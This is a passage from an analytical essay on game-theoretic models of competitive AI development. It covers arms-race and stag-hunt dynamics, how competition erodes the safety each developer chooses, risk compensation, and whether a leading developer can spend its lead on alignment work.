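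Jervis thought the dilemma worked most strongly on leaders who did not understand it. If they assume that everyone knows their intentions are peaceful, they take a rival's alarm as a sign of guilt. When the US Senate was considering the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested that any nation that felt threatened by it should remember the biblical saying that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them. Voicing suspicion can also make matters worse. In the stag hunt, a hunter who says he doubts the others gives them a reason to doubt him, which in turn gives him a better reason to leave.

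According to Jervis, fear of being exploited is the strongest force. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does before responding. Opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought the United States could wait, because a Soviet lead would not endanger it. Supporters thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviet Union got the bomb first. In the case of AI, the same disagreement would be over v. A developer that could recover from a few months' delay needs much less trust than one that expects to lose everything.

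But suspicion is sometimes correct. Jervis noted that British leaders in the 1930s, partly because of their beliefs about what caused the First World War, treated Hitler as someone with limited grievances whom they could reassure. Their policy would have suited a Germany content with the existing order, but it helped destroy Europe.

### How fear spreads from a few committed racers

Schelling's rational players stayed calm partly because they knew how large the danger was. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) gave each player private information about its own preferences and found that fear can then spread between rational players without accidents or false alarms.

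In their model, two states decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get 0. A state that stays unarmed while the other builds loses d, and a state that builds alone gains a small amount μ. Building also has a financial, political or moral cost, which the paper calls c but is written here as k to avoid confusion with the shared cost of an AI race. Each state knows its own k but only the probabilities of the other's possible values. Both states know that k is always below d, so either would rather build than stay unarmed while the other builds.

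If k is less than μ, a state builds regardless of what the other state does. Such committed states may be very rare. For any other state, the best outcome is that nobody builds, as in a stag hunt.

A state whose k is only just above μ would barely prefer to stay unarmed even if it were certain that its rival would too. A small chance that the rival is committed to building is therefore enough to make it build. A slightly more reluctant state must then allow for both committed rivals and barely reluctant ones, and it may decide to build as well. The same reasoning can then lead more and more reluctant states to build.

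Let F(k) be the probability that a rival's cost of arming is k or lower. If all such rivals arm, a state with cost k expects to lose F(k) × d by staying unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström's "multiplier condition" is that F(k) × d is at least k for every possible k. When it holds, each state prefers arming to the risk of staying unarmed, so fear leads states with higher and higher costs to arm. For any positive chance μ of meeting a committed state, even one in a million, the only equilibrium is then for both sides to arm with certainty. When the condition fails and μ is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which some states stay unarmed.

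Abraham and colleagues leave private information to future work, but Baliga and Sjöström's reasoning can partly address it. Suppose h is 2 for both developers, but each has a private estimate of c. A developer knows only that its rival's estimate is equally likely to be anywhere from 1.9 to 2.9.

1. A developer with an estimate below 2 races regardless. There is a 10% chance that the rival is one of these.
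2. No developer can therefore be more than 90% sure that its rival will hold back. At 90%, restraint pays only for those whose estimate is above 2/0.9, or 2.22. The chance that the rival races is now 32%.
3. With at most a 68% chance of the rival's restraint, a developer would need an estimate of about 2.95 to hold back. Nobody's estimate is that high, so everyone races.

Nine out of ten possible developers would have kept a pact with a rival they trusted.

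If the estimates instead range from 1.9 to 11.9, only 1% of developers race regardless of what they expect rivals to do. That leads those with estimates up to about 2.02 to race as well, which brings the total to 1.2%, and the process stops just below 1.3%. Everyone else can safely hold back. Universal racing is still a second equilibrium, but developers would reach it only if they began by putting the chance of a rival racing above about 80%. If they began at 50%, only the 21% with estimates below 4 would race. Once developers worked this out, they would fear rivals less, and even fewer would race.

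The two cases differ in how many developers are close to racing. A developer that estimates c at 2.5 can tolerate a 20% chance that its rival races. In the narrow range, 60% of possible rivals have lower estimates and are quicker to race, compared with only 6% in the wide range.

In Baliga and Sjöström's own model, an even spread of costs always leads to an arms race. A state with twice the cost of arming tolerates only about twice the risk, and the number of states with lower costs grows at least as fast. In RAND's game, tolerance rises much more steeply at first. A developer with an estimate of 2 accepts no risk that its rival will race, while one with an estimate of 4 accepts even odds.

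The share of committed racers therefore does not by itself determine whether every developer races. Suppose 10% of developers race regardless and the rest all estimate c at 2.45, the average for the uncommitted developers in the narrow range. The rest need to be 82% sure that their rival will hold back, and they can be 90% sure, so they hold back too. Fear spread through the narrow range because some developers were only slightly less inclined to race than the committed ones, others slightly less inclined than those, and so on. Baliga and Sjöström make the same point about an earlier model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, in which states are either greedy or seeking security. With no states in between, a few greedy ones do not cause a general arms race.

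These calculations treat the private estimates as independent. AI developers read much of the same research and could revise their estimates after talking to one another, but it is unclear whether this would help. Baliga and Sjöström concluded that a common influence on both sides would not change their result as long as enough private difference remained. They also cite work by the economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin showing that strongly correlated preferences can also leave only one equilibrium.

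### What talk can repair

Baliga and Sjöström then let the states talk before choosing. This is "cheap talk", meaning that states can send any message without penalty and nobody has to act on it. Every state wants its rival to stay unarmed, so every state has a reason to sound peaceful. In the simplest arrangement, states that are more inclined to arm call themselves hawks and the others call themselves doves. Baliga and Sjöström prove that an arms race then follows whatever the states say.

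A stranger arrangement works, in which the states most inclined to arm and those most reluctant to arm both say "Dove". Only those in the middle, which are fairly tough but would rather match their rival than exploit it, say "Hawk".

- If both say "Hawk", neither builds. Each has learned that the other is not one of the committed states.
- If one says "Hawk" and the other "Dove", both build.
- If both say "Dove", reluctant states stay unarmed and very tough ones build.

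The fairly tough states accept a greater risk of an arms race in return for knowing what their rival will do. Their honesty also helps the reluctant states. Because the fairly tough states don't say "Dove", a state that does is very probably harmless, and too few dangerous states remain in that group for fear to spread.

For example, suppose the costs of arming are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with d = 1.25 and μ = 0.01, so that 1% of states are committed. Without talk, both sides always arm. With talk, Baliga and Sjöström's equations imply that 14% of states are very tough, 6% are fairly tough and 80% are reluctant. Two states then both stay unarmed 65% of the time and both arm 13% of the time. In the other 22% of cases, a very tough state arms against a reluctant one that trusted it. As μ gets smaller, the chance that both stay unarmed approaches 100%.

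Talk cannot prevent every betrayal. A state committed to arming gains nothing by revealing that commitment, so any arrangement that sometimes keeps the peace will also sometimes leave a peaceful state exposed. Baliga and Sjöström compare two British attempts to limit naval competition with Germany. Before the First World War, Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913, and Germany gave a hawkish response. In 1935, a more dangerous German government agreed to limit its fleet to 35% of Britain's, but Hitler had no intention of keeping the agreement.

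Talk also has no effect if nobody believes it, which is always a possible equilibrium, and it cannot help in a prisoner's dilemma. Both limits apply to AI developers. A promise to slow down does little to reassure a rival that expects it to be broken. The founders of some leading AI companies have distrusted one another for years.

### When distrust is enough

The fear in Baliga and Sjöström's model depends on doubt on both sides. If everyone knows one state's preferences, that state can stop the fear from spreading. Suppose, in the narrow example, that one developer's estimate of c is 2.5 and its rival knows this for certain. There is a 90% chance that the rival's estimate is above 2, in which case it will hold back if it expects the first developer to do the same. The first developer needs only an 80% chance that its rival will hold back. Both can then hold back, even though the rival's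 estimate remains secret. A developer could therefore do some good by proving how seriously it takes the danger, even without learning anything about its rival. Simply saying so would not be enough, because a reckless developer could say the same thing. Verification, which would let developers check what others are doing, could also raise q directly.

Distrust is most likely to cause a race when the shared cost, c, is only a little larger than the gain from racing alone, h, and many developers are nearly indifferent between racing and holding back. If c is many times h, and the developers know this about one another, a few reckless developers should not be enough to start a race. Even then, a race can start if everyone already expects one.

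All this assumes that a developer becomes more willing to race when its rival does. If a second racer adds enough danger, a developer that expects its rival to race becomes less willing to race itself. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, found a similar division in a bargaining game. Each side's aggression makes the other more aggressive when conflict does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, it makes the other less aggressive. Advocates of an AI race usually expect a large advantage from being first, but those who fear extinction do not expect little damage, so it is unclear which case applies to AI.

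### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, American policymakers feared that the Soviet Union was deploying nuclear-capable missiles faster than the United States. According to *A Race to Extinction* in the Harvard International Review, this supposed "missile gap" pushed the United States to expand its own ballistic missile programme. By the early 1960s, it was clear that the United States had been ahead, but the mistaken belief had contributed to a build-up that increased the danger of accidents, miscalculation and escalation.

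A country that thinks its rival is already racing puts q close to zero, whether or not the belief is true. The missile gap fits the mechanism well in this respect.

The episode fits Baliga and Sjöström's model less well in other ways. The Americans were wrong about what the Soviet Union had, whereas in the model the uncertainty is about what the other side wants. The false belief was also only one cause of the build-up, since the United States kept deploying missiles after it had learned the truth. The episode shows that an error about a rival can speed up an arms race, but it does not show that the two countries would have held back if they had been well informed, or whether they were in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma.

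The Harvard International Review article, written in the early days of ChatGPT, compared the missile gap with American fears of an "AI gap" with China. It reported that a senior Microsoft executive had used the language of the missile gap, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had warned Congress that regulation could slow American companies to China's benefit. The article argued that the perception of a race might be enough to make companies and governments neglect safety, and could also prevent the international agreements that would reduce the fear.

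### Talk of a race

If beliefs about rivals can start a race, so can the people who influence those beliefs. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that describing AI development as a race could help to bring one about. They considered the dangers of both the rhetoric and an actual race, including less care over safety and a greater risk of conflict, and looked for other ways of describing AI that would encourage cooperation. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, likewise argued that the "AI arms race" narrative gets the risks wrong and creates new ones. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes a more recent collection of essays from the University of Cambridge, whose contributors warn that the idea of an arms race can be self-fulfilling whether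 or not it is accurate.

Distrust alone could make developers race by pushing their confidence in each other below the trust threshold. At c = 3, a developer that is 75% sure its rival will hold back also holds back. If speeches about an all-out race reduce its confidence to 60%, it will race, though only its opinion of the rival has changed. The rival hears the same speeches and may also take them as evidence of what the speakers' side is planning. In the example with the wide range of estimates, by contrast, developers would race only if the speeches persuaded them that a rival was more than 80% likely to race.

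Talk of a race can also limit the options people think of. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to extend a railway towards the Persian border with Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. The memorandum compared what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia did, and if both did, and it favoured building. Jervis pointed out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

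One objection is that some rivals really are racing. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh accepted that the rhetoric reflected real changes in strategy: companies were competing for a few talented researchers, and China had announced its aim to lead the world in AI. Roussel and colleagues report a later example, which the American Enterprise Institute used to argue against a moratorium on superintelligence. Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, had announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. More careful language in Washington would not make that investment disappear, and a government that ignored it could repeat Britain's mistake of the 1930s.

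Wu's announcement is good evidence that Alibaba intends to build superintelligence if it can, but it doesn't tell us much about what the Chinese government would do if it were confident that the United States had stopped. Chinese leaders can cite American investments and speeches as similar evidence, so each side may have accurate reports of what the other is doing and still be wrong about whether the other would accept a pause.

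## How competition lowers the safety each developer chooses

In the games so far, a developer either races or holds back. A real developer also decides how much safety work to do, and competition can gradually reduce that amount. In the 2013 paper *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose its level of safety and worked out how far the teams would cut it.

### Capability, safety and enmity

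In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability x, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. (The paper writes capability as c, but c is already used above for the shared cost.) Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. The team with the highest score, x − s, builds its AI first. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

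A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team does not mind who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

µ measures how much capability matters compared with precautions. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If µ is 1, that lets a team with no capability tie with a fully cautious team of the greatest possible capability. If µ is 10, precautions rarely decide the winner.

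Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5 and an enmity of 1. If both choose a safety level of 0.6, the stronger team wins with a score of 0.1, and the weaker team gets nothing. But the weaker team could win by lowering its safety to just under 0.4, which would be worth almost 0.4 to it. The stronger team would then have a reason to lower its own safety. Armstrong and colleagues describe this as a ratchet, in which each team lowers its safety a little in response to the others until none gains by lowering it further.

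Developers usually stop cutting safety before it reaches zero, because a team that wins with fewer precautions is more likely to cause a disaster. In Tan's model, however, the danger cancels out, so it doesn't affect each player's decision.

### Where the cutting stops

The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

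- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s and losing to an equally careful rival is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es. The expected gain is ε × es/µ.
- It had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

In equilibrium, the gain and the loss are equal, so each developer chooses a safety level of s = µ/(en), or 1 if that is lower. For example, two bitter rivals (e = 1) with µ = 1 each choose 0.5.

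Now let each team know its own capability but not its rivals'. A team with capability x wins if all n − 1 rivals are weaker, which has probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. A weak team will probably lose, and its own precautions matter only if it wins, so it gives up little by dropping them. Stronger teams are more careful. This brings scores closer together than capabilities, and a small cut in safety then overtakes more rivals than it otherwise would. If s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability, equating gain and loss gives

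es(n − 1) = x(1 − s′).

The solution is s = x/(en − e + 1), again with a maximum of 1. With two teams and e = 1, each team's safety level is half its capability.

When every team's capability is public, only the top two teams matter. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by choosing safety below s − Δ. Winning is then worth almost s − Δ to the runner-up, and losing is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The runner-up has no reason to challenge if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is ahead by 0.2 chooses 0.2 if enmity is 1 and 0.4 if enmity is 0.5. It chooses full safety only if its lead is at least e.

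Armstrong and colleagues then averaged over all possible capabilities to get the overall risk of disaster. With private information, the strongest of n teams has an average capability of µn/(n + 1), and dividing this by en − e + 1 gives the winner's average safety. With public information, the average lead is µ/(n + 1), and dividing this by e gives the winner's average safety. Both safety averages are lower when the maximum of 1 applies, because a very strong team or a very long lead cannot raise safety above 1. The table uses µ = 1.

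| Teams and enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Cutting safety leaves the teams worse off. If two bitter rivals both chose full safety, each would have an even chance of winning a safe prize, for an expected value of 0.5. In equilibrium, each expects 0.25 if nobody has any information and 0.17 in the other two cases. When capabilities are known, the stronger team wins whether or not the teams cut safety, so cutting it only makes that team's victory more dangerous.

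### Enmity, numbers and information

More enmity can make this race more dangerous but never safer. It raises es, the value of winning instead of a rival, without changing what a developer loses by cutting safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses this to analyse a proposal that AI companies pledge part of any enormous profits to good causes. If a company minds losing money to those causes less than losing it to a rival, the pledge works like lower enmity. Suppose two bitter rivals each pledge half the prize, and both consider the donation only 20% as bad as a disaster. By the paper's formula, their effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.56. A leader ahead by 0.2 then raises its safety from 0.2 to 0.36.

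Extra teams also usually increase the risk. When nobody has any information, cutting safety by ε adds ε/µ to a team's chance of winning, however many rivals it has. But a team with more rivals is less likely to win without the cut, so it has less to lose by taking the risk. When capabilities are public, more teams mean a smaller average gap between the top two. With µ = 1, the gap averages one-third with two teams and one-sixth with five.

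When each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters enough, adding teams lowers the risk instead of raising it. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team seldom beats many rivals. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the formulas give a 3% risk for two teams and 1.3% for five. Armstrong and colleagues still thought that the most useful way to change the number of teams was to encourage mergers, because splitting teams would help only in very specific situations.

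Less intuitively, a team never takes more precautions after learning its own capability, and any team below the maximum capability takes fewer. A team that knows its capability chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1). Since x is at most µ and e is at most 1, this is never more than µ/(en), the level it would have chosen without knowing it.

Whether the risk is higher when teams also know about their rivals depends on µ and e. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, public information is safer than private information when µ = 1, as the table shows. When µ = 4, the risk is 12% with public information and 5% with private information. Under private information, a dangerous outcome requires every team to be weak, which becomes very unlikely as µ grows, whereas under public information it only requires the top two teams to be close.

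Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to the no-information case because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Developers that publish test results have since moved towards the public-information case, at least for the models they release. Under the assumptions of Armstrong and colleagues' race model, that change by itself makes the race more dangerous.

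### What the model leaves out

Rivals are the only reason to hurry in this model. A team with no competitors always chooses full safety, because finishing sooner has no benefit for it. Real companies want revenue early, and governments may want new medicines or weapons early, so either might take risks even without a race. Because the model treats competition as the source of all the danger, it cannot be used to measure how much competition actually contributes.

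Each team also knows exactly how likely a disaster is at every level of safety, and chooses the level that is best for itself. Overconfident researchers, like those Yudkowsky describes, would choose even less safety. On the other hand, each team chooses only once, and it cannot drop out, wait until it understands the technology better, or agree with the others to slow down.

Two other simplifications affect the value of a lead. In the model, the team with the highest score always wins, so luck has no effect, and the leader can turn its entire lead into safety. In practice, a leader might not be able to do that if alignment research is unfinished.

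For these reasons, the percentages are not forecasts. A 67% risk follows from setting µ and e to 1, and the paper gives no way to measure either for actual AI developers. The directions of the effects are more useful, and later models have tested which of them hold when the assumptions change.

### When the stronger side can lose

In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck to a race between two states. The state with the higher score is more likely to win, by an amount that depends on its lead and on the "decisiveness" of the race, m. The odds in the leader's favour are e^(m × lead), where e here is the mathematical constant (about 2.718) and the lead is the difference in scores. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 65% chance of winning. As m grows without limit, the leader's chance of winning approaches 100%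 and the model approaches the 2013 one.

Less decisive races are usually safer, because a state that can lose by bad luck however fast it goes has less reason to risk disaster for a little more speed. With private information or no information, risk always rises with decisiveness unless the risk is already zero.

Luck also affects whether public information makes a race safer. Two states that learn they are close have a strong reason to cut safety, while two that learn they are far apart have less reason to. In the 2013 model, the danger from close races can outweigh the benefit of discovering a wide gap. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the benefit outweighs the danger unless the race is very decisive. In a simulation with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information was safer than private information when m was below about 6. Not knowing one's own capability was at least as safe as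 private information throughout.

The paper illustrates this with one historical case for each combination:

| | Small gap between rivals | Large gap between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities private** | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Intercontinental missiles in the 1950s: high risk |
| **Capabilities public** | The space race: high risk | States that joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

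South Africa built nuclear weapons secretly and did not provoke a race. But when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States saw that it was slightly behind, so Eisenhower gave priority to a satellite programme that had been running late. A test failed in December, and a launch succeeded the following month.

These cases illustrate the mechanism but do little to test it. There is only one case in each square, and each could fit for other reasons. The evidence is mostly about speed and spending, and little of it shows how many precautions each side gave up. South Africa also had reasons for secrecy unrelated to avoiding a race, such as fear of isolation or retaliation.

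The early history of the atomic bomb is a better example of decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would help. American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. As the estimates narrowed, governments became confident that a bomb was feasible, American scientists began to conceal their work, and funding increased enormously. Emery-Xu and colleagues infer that governments accept more danger as success starts to look certain. They warn that hype about rapid and certain progress can have the same effect even if it is wrong.

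In another version of the model, the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, so overall safety is a weighted average of the two states' safety levels. Both states then choose less safety, because each bears the full loss of speed from its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. In the earlier examples, a second racer who added danger could make restraint more attractive. The results differ because Emery-Xu and colleagues divide a fixed amount of danger between the two states, while the second racer in those examples brought extra danger that its restraint would have avoided.

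In some models, a close race is not the most dangerous kind. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models states that can deploy a technology now or wait until they have learned to make it safer. If the rivals are bitter enemies and the laggard is not too far behind, the laggard may risk deploying early because it expects to lose otherwise. Catching up would then make it more patient and lower the shared risk. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up. Helping a laggard could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how capable the laggard already is and how much it fears losing.

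### More companies, more speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) models firms that each divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, spreading the same total resources over more firms increases the share spent on speed and makes AGI, if it arrives, more likely to cause an existential catastrophe.

In this model, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but does not always make it more dangerous. According to the Harris School of Public Policy's (2026) account of the work, when there are few firms, extra resources may let them spend more on safety as well as speed. Limiting access to computing power could backfire in that case. A firm that credibly commits to caution can also lead its rivals to slow down, because they have less to fear from being a little later.

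*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) fixes safety spending at 5% of each lab's computing power and lets labs choose how much to spend on making their models more capable. This choice sets a lab's speed, which affects safety because a slower lab has more time to learn how to control each new level of capability. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any lab destroys what all of them stood to gain.

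| Racing labs | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the dangerous period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The dangerous period begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. If three labs followed the shared rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would spend 0.06% on capability research, the period would last 69 months, and the risk would fall to 6%.

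Gan separated two causes of the difference. Each lab wants to beat the others to the prize, and each takes account of only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. If the prize were awarded by lottery, so that speed didn't help a lab win, research would fall from 50% to 0.33% and the risk to 12%. If the labs still competed but each counted all the danger from its own research, research would be 3.1% and the risk 33%. Neither cause alone produces results close to those of the full race, because each strengthens the other.

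Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the value of a head start until three labs chose to spend half their computing power on research. Gan therefore assumed the race and calculated its effects. The effect of adding labs also depends on how their dangers combine. The table assumes that total danger at any given speed is the same however many labs there are. If each lab instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

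In the 2013 model, openness can lead a team to cut safety by showing it that a rival is close. Here, openness could instead remove the reason to race. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, because each lab's research would advance them all together. The labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule. Real releases would achieve only part of this, because they are late and incomplete, and foreign rivals can read them too.

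### When safety advances invite more speed

If safety work makes AI less dangerous, a developer may respond by building it faster. Economists call this risk compensation. Sam Peltzman, an economist, argued in 1975 that drivers had largely cancelled out recent improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously.

Making a powerful system safer can lead a state to take more risk. Suppose a state can deploy a powerful system with a 30% risk of disaster or a weaker one with a 5% risk, and it chooses the weaker one because the powerful one is too dangerous. Researchers then halve the powerful system's risk to 15%, which the state finds acceptable. The state switches to the powerful system, and the risk it takes triples from 5% to 15%. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that when rivals are not deploying the riskiest technologies, this kind of risk compensation will weaken or reverse the effect of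 making those technologies safer.

This can happen without any rivals. *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, models a single lab that chooses a level of capability, C, after others have done an amount of safety work, S. The probability of survival is exp(−C/S), and the lab gets C + k if everyone survives and 0 otherwise. Here k is how much better the lab considers a world without AI than a catastrophe. The lab's best choice is C = S − k, or zero if S is less than k.

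When k = 1, the lab builds nothing with one unit of safety work, and survival is certain. With two units, it chooses C = 1, and the chance of survival is 61%. With four, it chooses C = 3, and the chance is 47%. Each increase in safety work makes a catastrophe more likely because the lab adds enough capability to more than cancel the safety benefit. If k is zero, the chance of survival is 37% however much safety work anyone does.

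The post's author chose this survival formula to isolate the effect and did not claim to know how large it is for AI. A reader objected that compensation requires "meaningful restraint", with developers holding back a good deal because of danger. A developer already going as fast as it can cannot speed up in response to a safety advance, so the advance makes it safer. The author agreed there was little restraint at the time but thought this could change as systems became more dangerous.

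Gan's model lies between the two extremes because three racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and could spend more. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept the same speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs respond by raising the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. For the larger improvements Gan tried, speeding up cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk.

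Safety research is still worth doing during a race, and developers may offset the least of its benefit in the fiercest races. They are most likely to cancel the benefit entirely by speeding up when they are being careful, because fear of disaster is then limiting their speed. A developer could avoid this by deciding how fast to go before it learns how well the safety work has gone, though competition would make it harder to keep to that decision.

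### The race to the top

All the models of speed and safety above treat precautions as a competitive disadvantage. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has long argued that they can also be an advantage. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and uses market-like forces to make others adopt them. Rivals can copy the safety techniques it publishes, and they may have to match its practices to attract the best people.

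Amodei's main example is recruiting. Many candidates have joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. When such a candidate accepts, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. Once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei reports that a similar effect sometimes occurs with customers and the media.

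In the 2013 model, suppose that the staff and customers a team gains through its precautions make up for half the speed it loses, so that full safety lowers its score by 0.5 points instead of 1. This has the same effect as doubling µ. For two bitter rivals that started at µ = 1, the risk falls from 50% to zero with no information, from 67% to 33% with private information, and from 67% to 42% with public information. If the gains made up for all the lost speed, every team would choose full safety despite the competition.

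How far competition lowers safety depends largely on how much of the work that prevents a catastrophe customers will pay for. Customers can notice whether an AI system follows instructions, makes things up or embarrasses them in front of their own clients, and they will pay for one that does well on these counts. They have much less reason to pay for a reduction in the chance that AI kills everyone, because they can't observe the reduction and people who buy a cheaper, faster system benefit from it just as much.

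Economic theory supports both halves of this reply. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, with risks such as toxic output, malicious use and misinformation. Competition generally makes the businesses invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, which fits Amodei's view. But the supplier may invest too little, because it does not receive the full value of making the language model safer. Frontier developers are in the supplier's position and are mostly responsible for alignment.

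The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. An accident that caused human extinction would be an extreme case, since no customers or courts would remain to hold the company responsible. A company that delays a release for more testing also risks losing customers to less cautious rivals.

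Some safety work helps a developer commercially and may also be a step towards alignment. *Notes on risk compensation* gives the example of training models on human feedback, which makes them more reliable, other things being equal. The post suggests that such work may also make some labs comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would. The safety work that markets reward most could therefore also be the work that most encourages developers to move faster.

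Amodei's recruiting story is first-hand evidence that companies notice why they lose candidates, but he has a stake in the theory, and a rival can be interested in a safety practice without spending computing power on it. Several AI companies have adopted similar safety frameworks, but Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that shared pressure from regulators could explain this as well as Anthropic's example could. The evidence would be more convincing if rivals adopted a costly practice soon after losing staff or customers for lacking it, when no regulator was asking for it.

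Amodei does not claim that the upward pressure always wins. In the same essay, he writes that "commercial competition driving a race to the bottom is very real" and admits that a company must be near the front to have the most influence, and that trying to be there speeds up the whole field. Fortune (2026) quoted him in February as saying that Anthropic was under an "incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made things even harder. This suggests that Anthropic's precautions recover only part of their commercial cost.

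Staff can also leave. The same month, the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma quit Anthropic and, according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026), said the safety team constantly faced "pressures to set aside what matters most". If researchers choose employers by their safety record, departures like this should hurt a company and give it a reason to improve. But Sharma described this pressure at a company that many people had joined because of its safety practices.

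## Whether the leader can spend its lead on alignment

Some advocates of racing agree that an AI system built in a hurry could kill everyone. They think a careful developer should get far ahead, slow down at the critical moment, and finish alignment before anyone catches up. In the 2013 race model, a longer lead does increase safety. But a real leader can follow this plan only if its lead outlasts the alignment research.

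### The safe-lead argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that the United States and its allies should have a "healthy lead" over China so that they could "cash in" parts of it for safety. For example, they might delay for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or move much of their computing power from capability research to alignment. He thought a two-year lead would give them room to do this, but a two-month lead would leave no margin. He also thought the leader could make other countries follow safety rules, as the United States had done with nuclear technology by offering help with peaceful uses in exchange for non-proliferation.

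Dario Amodei described a similar plan in early 2025, in an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk. He said that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it could perhaps spend six months making its systems safe and still be in front. If the two countries were level, each would have to worry that the other's AI was unsafe and that the other would use it to dominate, and he saw no good options. Amodei expected that the United States would need to speed up somewhat, but pointed out that the more it did, the less time it would have to be careful. He therefore put more hope in holding China back through export controls on advanced chips.

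In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argued that democracies could not simply slow down. He thought the recipe for powerful AI was so simple that if one company did not build it, others would build it nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, because the technology is so valuable and nobody could enforce an agreement to stop. He thought only "a slight moderation" of the pace was possible. By denying autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment, democracies could hold them back for a few years and "spend" that time building more carefully. A common legal framework would restrain the race between the democracies' own companies.

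### How long the lead has to be

The moment of danger is the point at which the leader's next system could escape control. If alignment is still unfinished then, the leader stops making its AI more capable and works on alignment alone. The plan succeeds only if its lead at that moment is longer than the time still needed to finish alignment.

With Amodei's figures, the leader has ample time to finish alignment. It is 24 months ahead and alignment needs another six months of work, which leaves 18 months to spare. If the lead is only two months and the work still takes six, the follower reaches the moment of danger four months before alignment is ready. The leader must then either let a less careful rival go first or switch on its own system before alignment is ready. It cannot count on the follower to pause too, because the leader's pause improves the follower's chance of winning, as in the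 world where only the laggard races.

A careful developer that races now to lengthen its lead also brings the moment of danger nearer, which leaves more alignment work to do when that moment arrives. All figures in this invented example are in months, and the first three columns count from today.

| | Leader reaches danger | Follower reaches danger | Alignment ready | Lead | Alignment work left |
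|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader goes at its normal pace | 21 | 30 | 24 | 9 | 3 |
| Leader races | 12 | 30 | 24 | 18 | 12 |
| Leader races, follower speeds up | 12 | 22 | 24 | 10 | 12 |
| The same, but alignment also speeds up | 12 | 22 | 20 | 10 | 8 |

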